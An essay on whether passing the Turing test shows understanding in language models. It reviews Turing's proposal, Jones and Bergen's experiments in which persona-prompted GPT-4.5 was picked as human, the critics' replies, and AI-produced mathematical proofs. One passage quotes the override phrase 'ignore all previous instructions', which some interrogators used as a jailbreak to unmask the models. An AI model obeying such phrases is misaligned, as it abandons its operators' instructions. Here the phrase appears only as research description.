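# Does passing the Turing test show that a language model understands or thinks?

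## Turing's test and the experiments that language models passed

In the Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with a machine and with another human, and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if people cannot reliably tell. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a substitute for asking whether machines can think, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued over it ever since.

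For most of that time, no machine came close to passing the test. That changed with large language models, which are neural networks that companies train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and hold conversations. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, people who chatted with a person and a language model at the same time picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Whether this result is a reason to think that GPT-4.5 thinks or understands what it writes depends partly on what the test can establish and partly on how the experimenters ran it.

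### Turing's proposal

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to answer it in that form. He argued that settling it by the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" would mean taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. Later in the paper, he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and questions them in typed messages to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator misidentify them, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

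Because the players type their answers, the interrogator can't see or hear them but can ask about anything. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The imagined answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is off by 100. Such a mistake could help a player seem human. Turing remarked that slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to be a machine.

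Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. These are the paper's best-known numbers, and people have often mistaken the prediction for a pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Turing Test*, treats the percentage and the length of the game as adjustable features of the test, which Turing fixed only for his prediction. He did not say how long a proper test should last, how many games it needs or what should motivate the judges. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026), in 1952 he described a version in which a jury questions a single contestant, said that the judges should not be experts on machines, and guessed that success was at least 100 years away.

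### Two readings of a pass

On one reading of the Turing test, which can be called the definitional reading, thinking is the ability to pass the test, so anything that can pass it thinks. A single possible exception would refute this. The philosopher Ned Block offered a famous candidate, an imagined machine that converses sensibly by looking up replies that people stored in advance.

On the weaker, evidential reading, a pass is evidence of thinking, which other evidence can strengthen or defeat. Turing wrote of replacing one question with another, which suggests the definitional reading, and many philosophers have understood him that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues for the evidential reading, partly because Turing stated his own forecast in terms of probabilities. The evidential reading also fits his argument that people who cannot tell the two players apart have no grounds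 for calling only the human intelligent.

The choice affects how much the details of an experiment matter. If passing is evidence, one short game against inexperienced players is weak evidence, and a long series against varied and skilled players is much stronger.

### Earlier claims

Programs fooled some people long before language models existed. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, followed hand-written rules, yet people credited it with human qualities, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. From 1991 to 2019 the Loebner Prize gave a bronze medal to the best chatbot in a regular contest. It reserved a silver medal and $25,000 for one that could fool half the judges in a three-player game, but no program ever won it. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at a competition, and the organisers announced a pass, citing Turing's 70% forecast. It posed as a 13-year-old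 boy from Ukraine, which may have made judges more forgiving of its limited conversation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, describes its replies as largely canned, childish and evasive. The trial was also small, and a program called PC Therapist had already fooled half its judges in 1991.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen started with the two-party Turing test, in which the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is a person or a machine. Their paper *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports a public online version in which GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best prompt and 6% with its worst, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled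 follow-up in which judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, still less often than they did real people.

A two-party score is hard to interpret, because a judge inclined to call everybody human will pass almost anything. The three-party Turing test removes that problem because the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time, knows there is exactly one of each, and must decide which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this version with 126 psychology students and again with 158 paid workers from the recruitment site Prolific.

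Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as a witness, one of the two players being questioned. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side in an interface that resembled a messaging app, and had up to five minutes before giving a verdict. The language models replied after a short delay that grew with the length of the messages, so that instant replies would not identify them as machines. After exclusions, the analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

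Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and it included background such as the rules of the game and recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play a shy, slangy 19-year-old who knows internet culture. Jones and Bergen had chosen this character and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

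The table shows win rates, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50%. The last column comes from a later experiment with longer games.

| Machine witness | Students | Online workers | Both groups | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
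| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

The experiment included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention. A machine that nobody can tell from a person should win about half its games, but so would any machine if the interrogators chose at random. They correctly identified the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so they were paying at least some attention, and the test could reveal a difference where one existed.

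GPT-4.5's result does not depend on this check, because its win rate with the persona prompt was significantly above 50% in both groups. LLaMa's result does depend on it, because LLaMa won 49 of 108 games among the students, and the claim that it passed there relies on a fairly small sample not showing that it did worse than chance.

The results look even stronger against Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Across both groups combined, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met that threshold even with the plain prompt, although they narrowly missed it among the students alone.

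Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment to find out whether five minutes had been too short. In it, 205 online workers played 396 15-minute games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, only marginally above chance, and LLaMa won 56%. ELIZA did worse than before.

### Whether this was a pass

The persona prompt has drawn the most criticism. It told the model to make typos, skip punctuation and be bad at maths, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human*. Marcus sees it as a repeat of Goostman's Ukrainian schoolboy, a character whose manner makes the judge less suspicious. The results give this objection some support, since with the plain prompt neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

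Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train the same manner into a model without any prompt. A model with no instructions would fail for a trivial reason, because its replies would reveal that it was an AI. Turing's wording supports them, since he asked whether a computer could play well once somebody had given it "an appropriate programme". But Jones and Bergen concede that the failure under the plain prompt matters. The models could produce humanlike conversation but could not easily work out what would seem humanlike to a stranger, so people supplied that part. The persona prompt therefore does not invalidate the pass, though on the evidential reading some of the credit belongs to the prompt's writers.

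Critics also object that the judges were laypeople with no reward for being right. Turing did ask for average interrogators, so lay judges are faithful to his proposal, but it is less clear that they make the test hard. In the three-party games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy, which suggests that ordinary familiarity helps little. In the earlier public test, however, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, did better. Nobody in the three-party experiments was a specialist in catching chatbots, and Jones and Bergen list expert judges, payment for accuracy and practice with feedback among the things still to try.

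Critics also object to the length of the games. Marcus, who credits the researcher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out weaknesses in the paper's fine print, says that fooling many people briefly is very different from fooling a trained judge for hours. Temtsin and colleagues add that in a three-party game the two witnesses have to share the five minutes. The 15-minute experiment partly answers this objection. It cannot show whether GPT-4.5 would have kept its lead, because the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison. Among online workers, its win rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones. That drop could easily be chance, but it is also possible that more time helps the judges.

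In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their terms call for three judges who each interview every candidate for two hours, which is a much stricter test than fifteen minutes split between two conversations.

A subtler objection is that if the test is about whether people can tell a machine from a human, a machine that they pick as the human 73% of the time is, in a sense, distinguishable. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have found the real person in nearly three quarters of the games against GPT-4.5 with its persona. The participants could not discover this because they received no feedback between rounds. Jones and Bergen answer that people differ in the same way. If both players were human, one may well seem more human to most interrogators, perhaps because of personality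 or manner. The human witnesses also had no coaching, and might have matched the model if someone had told them to play a teenager who used slang too.

That reply seems right about whether the machine passed. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often, so the machine still passes if the interrogator goes wrong more often. The complaint does establish that the conversations differed in some systematic way, and that the judges drew the wrong conclusion from the difference.

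### A test without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues reject the claim that language models have passed Turing's test, arguing that no earlier experiment followed his instructions closely. They ran their own experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with the players in separate rooms and a practice session beforehand. Interrogators could take as long as they liked. In 37 games against GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, only one interrogator mistook the machine for the human.

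The team also played Turing's original game, with a man imitating a woman, because his wording implies that its results set the benchmark for a machine. Interrogators identified the players correctly in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is statistically no different from guessing. To meet that benchmark, a machine would have had to reduce interrogators' accuracy to about the same level, but they were right 97% of the time against GPT-4-Turbo.

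These results differ sharply from Jones and Bergen's, and the paper suggests that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. Its own data give that idea little support. Games against the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, close to the length at which GPT-5 and LLaMa did well, and a game's length did not predict whether the interrogator judged correctly.

The model and its prompt are at least as likely to explain the gap. GPT-4-Turbo was told to pose as a student at the university, make frequent grammatical errors and answer in formal language, which is odd in a chat between students. Jones and Bergen, by contrast, had searched for a persona that worked. In their study, GPT-4o, a close relative of GPT-4-Turbo, won only 21% of its games without a persona. The New Zealand result is good evidence that laypeople with no time limit can identify a weaker model that writes stiffly. Testing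 GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 with the persona prompt and no time limit would settle the matter, but neither team did this.

### A language model as the judge

When people can't tell two kinds of text apart, either the texts are too alike for any judge to distinguish, or they differ in ways a better judge could detect. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to find out which is the case by using language models as interrogators.

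One experiment used written answers to questions about what a character was thinking or doing in short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that a mistake about the story could not reveal who wrote the answer, and paired 120 answers from GPT-5 with 120 from people. Each of 1,920 human judges saw one pair and had to identify either the human's answer or the AI's. GPT-5 made the same number of judgements on the same pairs.

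The researchers scored the judges' sensitivity on a scale where zero means guessing and higher is better. People scored 0.77 when they had to find the AI's answer and 0.27 when they had to find the human's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks. This ability was new. In a matching experiment with the older GPT-4 as both writer and judge, the model did worse than people, and it was wrong more often than right when it had to find the human's answer. A simple statistical classifier that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors separated GPT-5's answers from the human ones with about 92% accuracy.

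So the human judges missed differences that were plainly in the text. A machine can pass because of its judges' limits, and it might fail with a sharper judge. It is unclear how far this applies to GPT-4.5's 73%, because the judges in this study compared finished answers and could not ask follow-up questions, and nobody had told GPT-5 to write like a person. GPT-5's answers stood out mainly for their dense punctuation and lack of typos, two habits that Jones and Bergen's persona prompt told the models to drop.

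## The case that behaviour is good evidence of thought

People cannot observe each other's thoughts directly, so they treat what others say and do as evidence that others think. Defenders of the Turing test ask why the same evidence should count for less when it comes from a machine.

### Turing's argument from other minds

In 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. He conceded that this might be the most logical position, but said that people instead adopt the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

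The convention puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, though it does not prove that anybody thinks, let alone a machine. Someone who accepts conversation as evidence of thought in people but not in machines has to name a relevant difference, and "it's a machine" only restates what is in dispute.

Turing also compared the conversation he had in mind to an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet why it compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The writer says that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would, and the writer replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Each question depends on the answer before it, so the writer could not keep answering from memory for long.

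### Dennett's defence

In *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) turned this into the best-known defence of the test. He argued that a short test can be a strong one if nothing could pass it without also being able to do many other things. Suppose we test whether a city is great by checking whether, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat French pike dumplings for lunch. Those things don't make a city great, but a city that offers them all on any given day will almost certainly have the rest of what great cities have. A government could build a dull town that had only the things on the list, but it would have little reason to.

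Dennett thought conversation works in the same way because it draws on so much knowledge. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence, or because "they" feared violence. Changing the verb changes who "they" are, and a reader needs to know something about committees and protesters to see it. An interrogator can raise any subject and combine it with any other, so the number of possible conversations grows too fast with their length for any builder to prepare for them all. Dennett concluded that, in practice, nothing unthinking would survive a searching, unrestricted interrogation. He later rejected the charge that this was behaviourism. He argued in *Turing's Brainchild* that whatever thinking is, it should have observable effects in the world, and that looking for them is ordinary science.

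Dennett defended the Turing test only when it is unrestricted and the people using it do so well. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) uses a distinction from Dennett's later work between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In a friendly conversation, an ordinary person has a simple exchange and notices nothing odd, while aggressive probing needs an expert who knows where a machine is likely to fail. Jones and Bergen's games were mostly friendly conversations. The interrogators could ask anything, but they were laypeople who often made small talk, and longer games gave them more time without making them better at probing.

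So GPT-4.5's wins do not meet Dennett's condition. A brief probe is informative only if what it samples is hard to produce without the wider ability being tested, and a few lines of teenage chat are much easier to produce than a great city's lunch menu. Language models might still pass a harder interrogation across the range of subjects Dennett had in mind. They now easily handle sentences like the one about the parade permit, which was his example of what makes the test difficult.

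### Intelligence and understanding

A system is generally intelligent if it does many kinds of mental task well. Understanding means grasping what those tasks are about, such as what the words mean or why an answer is right. Somebody could accept that language models are generally intelligent but doubt that they understand.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, make only the first claim. They argue that language models already have general rather than narrow intelligence, because the models can perform tasks that nobody trained them for. A user can invent a task, such as finding "equiantonyms" (opposites with the same number of letters), describe it in a sentence and get a competent attempt. Some critics say that a truly intelligent system must also be built in a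 particular way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that a good test should be sufficient by itself, and that a test which isn't sufficient needs improving.

They did not count fluent chat as such a test, because people naturally assume that a grammatical reply comes from an intelligent source. They called this the Chauncey Gardiner effect, after a film character whom everybody takes seriously because he looks serious. They considered a model's success at new tasks much better evidence than its success at seeming human.

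Agüera y Arcas (2022), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, had gone further and defended the second claim. He reported conversations with LaMDA, an earlier Google model. One involved a story in which Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer and Bob secretly moves them. LaMDA replied that Alice would look in the drawer, which requires keeping track of what she believes as well as where the glasses are. It also correctly said that a bowling ball dropped on a bottle breaks the bottle, while a violin dropped on a bowling ball breaks the violin. But he did not take everything LaMDA wrote at face value. When it named Crete as its favourite island, he called this bullshitting, since it had never been to an island.

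He mainly argues that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". He proposes dropping the idea of fake understanding if nobody can say how it would differ from real understanding. More recently, according to the Poggio Lab at MIT, he has argued that intelligence is prediction, whatever the predictor is made of, and that language models are really intelligent.

The argument about falsifiability is strong against critics who would accept no evidence at all, but weaker against those who propose a test of their own. Researchers can also look for evidence beyond conversation, by varying a problem to see whether a model still solves it or by examining the network's internal activity.

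In 2023 the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski compared conversations with language models that had led their interviewers to opposite conclusions. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine believed that LaMDA was sentient, whereas the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter put nonsense questions to GPT-3, received nonsense in return and judged the model clueless. Sejnowski suggested that a language model may reflect the intelligence of whoever is talking to it. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) summarises this idea as a reverse Turing test, in which the conversation tests the human.

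*A Perspective on Large Language Models, Intelligent Machines, and Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) objects that if cleverer questions draw cleverer answers, the result of a Turing test always depends partly on the interrogator. That is true, but it is also true of oral examinations, and poor answers to a weak examiner don't show that the student knows nothing. Even if it takes an expert's questions to draw out expert-level replies, the model must be able to produce them. Comparing the model to a mirror of its questioner also stops working when the model solves a problem that the questioner could not.

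### Does prediction require understanding?

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, think that learning to predict the next word well leads a language model to develop understanding. They therefore disagree with the common sceptical objection that a model only predicts the next word.

In 2023, Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. A reader who has followed the clues and motives can predict that name much better than one who knows only which words usually follow which. Training adjusts a network to reduce its prediction errors, so once it has learned the easy patterns, it can improve further only by representing something about the people and events that produced the text. Hinton was still defending this view in lectures in 2025,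 where he compared words to building blocks that change shape to fit their neighbours. He argued that, for both people and language models, understanding a sentence means finding a good fit between its words.

The argument shows that training pushes models towards understanding, but not how much any particular model understands. A network can also reduce its errors with shortcuts that work on most text and fail elsewhere. Sutskever himself said in November 2025 that current models generalise dramatically worse than people. His two statements are compatible, and together they imply that a model's understanding could be real but patchy.

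Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects that text is too limited a source to learn from. He estimates that a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. The child learns many things that people rarely write down, such as how objects move and what happens when you push them. He thinks a system must learn to predict the consequences of actions in the physical world to reach human-level intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, separately told audiences at Davos in January that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it.

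LeCun's objection is mainly about the limits of what language models can do, while the argument from prediction is about whether they understand anything. A system could follow a detective story or a proof and still have a poor understanding of how to stack plates.

### The argument in *Nature*

The fullest recent version of the behavioural case is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, whose fields are philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They say this does not require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike design, since no individual person is perfect or knows everything.

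Chen and colleagues argue that people infer one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anybody's head. In their view, no single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, says they sort this evidence into three levels. The lowest, the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries of a kind few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two levels.

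They then make an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. General intelligence would explain all the successes at once. A trick or a memorised answer might explain success at any one task, but explaining every success this way would require a new trick for each new field. The argument relies only slightly on GPT-4.5's 73%, and its conclusion would hold without it.

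One objection Chen and colleagues answer is that language models have no bodies. They reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent. This is only partly convincing. In a discussion on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story pointed out that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it human-centred bias when critics mention human abilities that involve moving about. The blog post *Turing cycles* similarly argues that human-level intelligence is a mix of different abilities, so the answer to the question in the title of Chen and colleagues' commentary is yes in one sense and no in another.

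They argue that success on new problems increasingly counts against the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine familiar patterns without grasping them. Some critics respond that the models only interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have seen. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) explained that this is hard to establish, because with data as complex as language, almost any new input lies outside the examples in some respect, and hardly anybody knows exactly what the training data contained.

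### Replies to Chen and colleagues

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that comparing language models with people is unfair because nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, which leaves intelligence as the only available explanation. The behaviour of language models has a rival explanation, since engineers built them and know that they work by predicting text. On this view, showing that a machine is intelligent would require behaviour that its known mechanism cannot fully explain.

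That standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day gave a complete account of how brain cells produce speech, people would still understand what they say. Explaining a mechanism rules out understanding only if the mechanism is incompatible with it, and "predicts the next word" doesn't show that. The phrase describes the task the network learned to perform but reveals little about how the network performs it. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, makes a similar point in Johnson's article when he says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

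The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the objection on Daily Nous. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but insists that the inference must use all the evidence, including where the behaviour came from. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance in an ordinary grocer's, but a glance would no longer be enough if they knew that skilled people had been making convincing imitations and might have stocked the shelves with them. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly calls it circular to build a system to produce the signs of thought and then use those signs to judge it.

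Training supplies the relevant difference that Turing's argument required. Developers train language models on a vast amount of human writing, so humanlike writing is weaker evidence of thought from a model than from a person, though how much weaker depends on the behaviour. A system could plausibly learn to sound like a shy teenager from examples of teenagers. It is much harder to see how imitation alone could produce a correct answer that no example contains. Even that would not be enough for Maudlin, who holds that a large enough table of stored answers could produce any output without intelligence. His argument rules out defining intelligence by output, but it doesn't settle how likely it is that existing machines produce their output without intelligence.

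Critics have also looked for cases where a model reaches the same answer as people in a different way. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe a study that asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but the models relied on different criteria and tended to give confident verdicts where people held back for lack of evidence. This is a good reason to distrust matching final answers, but the researchers still found the difference by studying behaviour, asking more questions and looking at the responses more closely.

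### Mathematics as evidence

Quattrociocchi and colleagues were unimpressed by the mathematics AI had produced by early 2026. Models had solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the researchers thought the models had done this mainly by quickly searching and recombining known techniques, and noted that some of those problems were more obscure than deep.

The evidence has since become much stronger. On 23 November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. To calculate either, one takes every possible choice of entries with one from each row and column, multiplies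 the entries in each choice together, and combines the products. The determinant gives half the products a minus sign, which makes a fast calculation possible, while the permanent adds them all. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut over ordinary numbers, meaning that no polynomial in the size of the grid bounds the number of additions and multiplications needed. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

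A defender of the behavioural view has good reason to count this proof as stronger evidence than any number of chats. The models could not have copied it, because nobody had found a proof before. Lean checks only whether the proof is valid, so a judge's expectations or liking for the model cannot affect the result. A long proof is also a severe version of Turing's oral examination, because one wrong step invalidates everything that depends on it. The problem itself is prominent, as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous question in the field.

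Even if a system searches through a huge number of attempts and keeps whatever a checker accepts, as a critic might suggest, it needs some way to pick out the promising ideas, because there are far too many possible proofs for blind search. Doing this well is much of what people mean by understanding mathematics. The critic's stronger objection is that a proof about permanents is not evidence that a model understands grief or knows what rain is. It is also weak evidence about GPT-4.5, an older model that passed the Turing test but proved nothing of the kind.

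### How researchers divide

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey of researchers who work on language and computers. They asked 480 people whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Among the 327 active researchers whose answers they analysed, 51% agreed. Agreement rose to about two thirds for models that also learn from other sources, such as images. Only about a third thought that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. Some of those who thought a text-trained model could understand language must therefore have doubted that a test like Turing's would show it.

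More recently, in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that 76% of the researchers it surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Chen and colleagues cite this figure to show how far their own conclusion departs from common opinion. But a researcher could agree with the 76% and still believe language models understand a good deal. The survey also came more than a year before the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

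## The case that the test measures imitation and the judges' expectations

Turing imagined interrogators who asked about sonnets, chess and arithmetic, but the people who judged GPT-4.5 mostly made small talk. Even if behaviour can be good evidence of thought, a pass is weak evidence when the judges are paying attention to something other than signs of thought.

### How the interrogators decided

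Jones and Bergen sorted the interrogators' questions in the five-minute games into categories, and a single game could fall into several. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about things like the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked whether the witness was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

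The reasons people gave for their verdicts followed the same pattern. The most common, at 27%, concerned linguistic style, such as a typo, followed by the flow of the conversation, at 23%. Some interrogators could report only a gut feeling. Interrogators were most accurate when they relied on how directly a witness handled questions, or on what the witness didn't know. One wrote that a witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". Turing foresaw that a machine might need to make arithmetic mistakes to pass as human, but he is unlikely to have expected that general ignorance would be one of the better signs of a human.

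Interrogators also did well when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to override what the model has been told to do. Few people tried these methods, and those who did may have been more skilled interrogators. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate answers about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because their training text contains many descriptions of both.

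They conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, and how badly it fits the interrogator's idea of an AI. This explains how a machine could beat real people, and also some of ELIZA's wins, since several interrogators judged it human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. The same machine could do better or worse in a few years if people's expectations change.

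Jones and Bergen deny that GPT-4.5 won through superficial tricks alone. To pass, a machine must seem more human than the real person in about half its games, so they argue that superficial flaws can make it lose but such tricks are not enough to make it win. They are right that slang would not save a program that kept losing track of the conversation. But when both witnesses can hold a conversation, style may well decide which one the judge picks. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model more intelligent. Jones and Bergen could have measured how much the tricks contribute by giving ELIZA the same slang and typos, but they did not try this.

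### Marcus's charge of gullibility

Marcus calls the Turing test "a test of human gullibility, not a test of intelligence". His main example is the program Eugene Goostman. He wrote at the time that its 2014 result, which its creator described as a milestone, showed only how easily people are fooled. When the program couldn't handle a question, it changed the subject, asked a question or made a joke. Marcus quoted one exchange in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has and Goostman answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" A decade later, Marcus judged that Goostman had contributed nothing of lasting value to AI.

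Goostman shows that a program can fool some judges with techniques that are useless for anything else, which is a good reason not to make fooling people a research goal. The example is less relevant to GPT-4.5, because developers did not build language models to pass the test, and people use the same technology to write software and prove theorems. Marcus accepts that the newer systems are better AI than the old ones.

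The interrogators in the three-party games went wrong because they had mistaken ideas about how people and machines write. "Gullibility" is also not quite the right word for this, since a gullible judge would take both witnesses for people, and these interrogators had to reject one. Marcus's broader point still holds, because the result depended on the judges' weaknesses.

Marcus also says that ChatGPT without a persona "gets beaten by ELIZA". This is true only of GPT-4o, which won 27 of its 125 games (about 21%), while ELIZA won 31 of 133 (23%). Three more wins would have put GPT-4o ahead. GPT-4.5 won 36% without a persona, though its lead over ELIZA was not statistically significant. Marcus also describes the models as straight "from the box", but even the plain prompt told them to seem human. The near tie still supports his argument, because GPT-4o can do vastly more than a 1960s program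 that matches keywords. A test that gives them about the same score is not ranking them by intelligence.

In 2014 Marcus proposed replacing the Turing test with a "comprehension challenge". A program would watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, such as why Russia invaded Crimea or why a character considered having somebody killed. Evasive answers would earn no credit. *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool* (Paritosh and Marcus, 2016) describes a version for stories, in which people play repeated rounds of a three-person game to produce the questions and well-supported answers. By 2025 nobody had fully carried out the challenge. Marcus put the cost at $25 million to $50 million, partly because the organisers would constantly need new questions that online reviews and plot summaries didn't already answer. He was willing to bet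 that no system then available would come close to human performance.

In the same post, he wrote that AI systems still lacked a lot, "particularly around reasoning, planning, and common sense". AI's mathematical results in 2026 have challenged the claim about reasoning. When OpenAI released a large batch of new results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system might be a real step towards artificial general intelligence or might have no use outside mathematics, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

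The next month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing". But he compared it to the victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat that did not generalise to much else. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied on the proof checker Lean and its library of over two million lines of mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing like it. (Marcus also repeated Alpöge's statement that the proof was 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke, and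 that the real length is about 60,000 pages.)

Marcus's complaint about reasoning has become narrower. He now doubts that success in mathematics will carry over to fields where nobody can check an answer automatically. This doubt is reasonable, and he says he predicted in 2024 that mathematics would benefit more than other fields. His comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model.

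### Fluency and shifting ideas of intelligence

In *The Turing Test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also uses chess, but to explain why a test can seem demanding until a machine passes it. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that he was wrong, because it won largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Mitchell argues that people are now learning from language models that fluent conversation, like chess, doesn't require general intelligence.

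She supports this with evidence from neuroscience that the brain networks for producing language are largely separate from those for reasoning and common sense. Some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic or play chess. This undermines the assumption that fluency and thought are the same ability, but it does not show that a language model is fluent without thinking, because a network trained on text might also learn to reason.

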